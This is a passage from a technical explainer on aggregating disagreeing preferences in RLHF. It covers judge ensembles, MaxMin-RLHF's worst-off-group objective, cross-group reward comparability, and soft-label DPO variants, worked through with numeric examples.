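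The gain in science was much smaller, from 0.406 for the best single judge to 0.412. The test used half of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, so the difference is less than one question, averaged over five training runs. The medicine result is harder to interpret because GPT-4o-mini, which scored the final answers, was also a training judge in one of the two pairs. This overlap alone does not guarantee a high score. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, a policy trained on GPT-4o-mini alone did worse than one trained on DeepSeek alone (0.296 versus 0.317).

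When language model judges disagree, one of them is often wrong, so ignoring the answer removes noise. If physicians disagreed for good reasons, ignoring the answer would remove their preferences from training. How often the policy wrote A would then depend on the reference policy and on how training changed its other answers. If the reference policy wrote A 80% of the time, nothing in the reward would move the trained policy toward 60%.

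### Optimizing for the worst-off group

A developer who keeps one reward function for each group can combine them during policy training instead of beforehand. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as MaxMin-RLHF. The objective maximizes the expected reward of whichever group does worst:

$$\max_\pi \min_g\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_g(y)]$$

Leaving out the KL penalty for simplicity, the results for the specialists depend on which answers are available. If the policy writes A with probability $a$ and B otherwise, the enthusiasts' average rating is $3 + 2a$ and the critics' is $3 - 2a$. The critics are worse off whenever $a$ is above zero, so the policy always writes B. If C is available, the policy always writes C, which everyone rates 4. With F and G, the policy writes each half the time, because any other mix would leave one group with an average below 3. Here the objective produces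 variety because the groups want different things, which no effective reward for a single answer can do.

The size of a group has no effect. If nine specialists favored A and one opposed it, the policy would still write B every time. This protects small groups, but it also makes the result depend on how the developer defines the groups. Putting each specialist in a separate group, for example, would give every one of them a veto.

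The objective also needs rewards that are comparable across groups. Preference comparisons do not provide them, because they leave the zero point of each group's rewards undetermined. If the critics' reward model output 11 for A and 13 for B instead of 1 and 3, the critics would never be the worst-off group, and the policy would maximize the enthusiasts' reward by always writing A. Ratings on a common scale would reduce this problem, although a group that rates strictly would still look worse off than one that rates generously.

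### Training the policy directly on vote shares

A developer can also train on soft labels with DPO, which treats $\beta \ln(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ as the reward of an answer, so the margin between A and B is

$$m = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\right]$$

As in a reward model, this margin keeps growing with majority labels but stops at 0.405 with soft labels. At that margin, the policy's odds for A are the reference odds multiplied by $1.5^{1/\beta}$, the same as in standard RLHF. The policy at which training stops therefore still depends on β and the reference policy.

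Furuta and colleagues (2024) use soft labels differently, in a method based on weighted geometric averages of the two answers' probabilities. For a pair with vote share $s$, the loss is the negative logarithm of the logistic function of $(2s-1)m$. A six-to-four vote multiplies the margin by 0.2, a unanimous vote by 1 and an even split by 0. At a margin of zero, the gradient for the six-to-four vote is −0.1, the same as with the ordinary soft-label loss. The ordinary gradient reaches zero at a margin of 0.405, but this one is still −0.096 there and negative at every finite margin. A contested pair changes the policy slowly, which limits the damage in a short training run, but on that pair alone the loss is lowest for a policy that always writes A.
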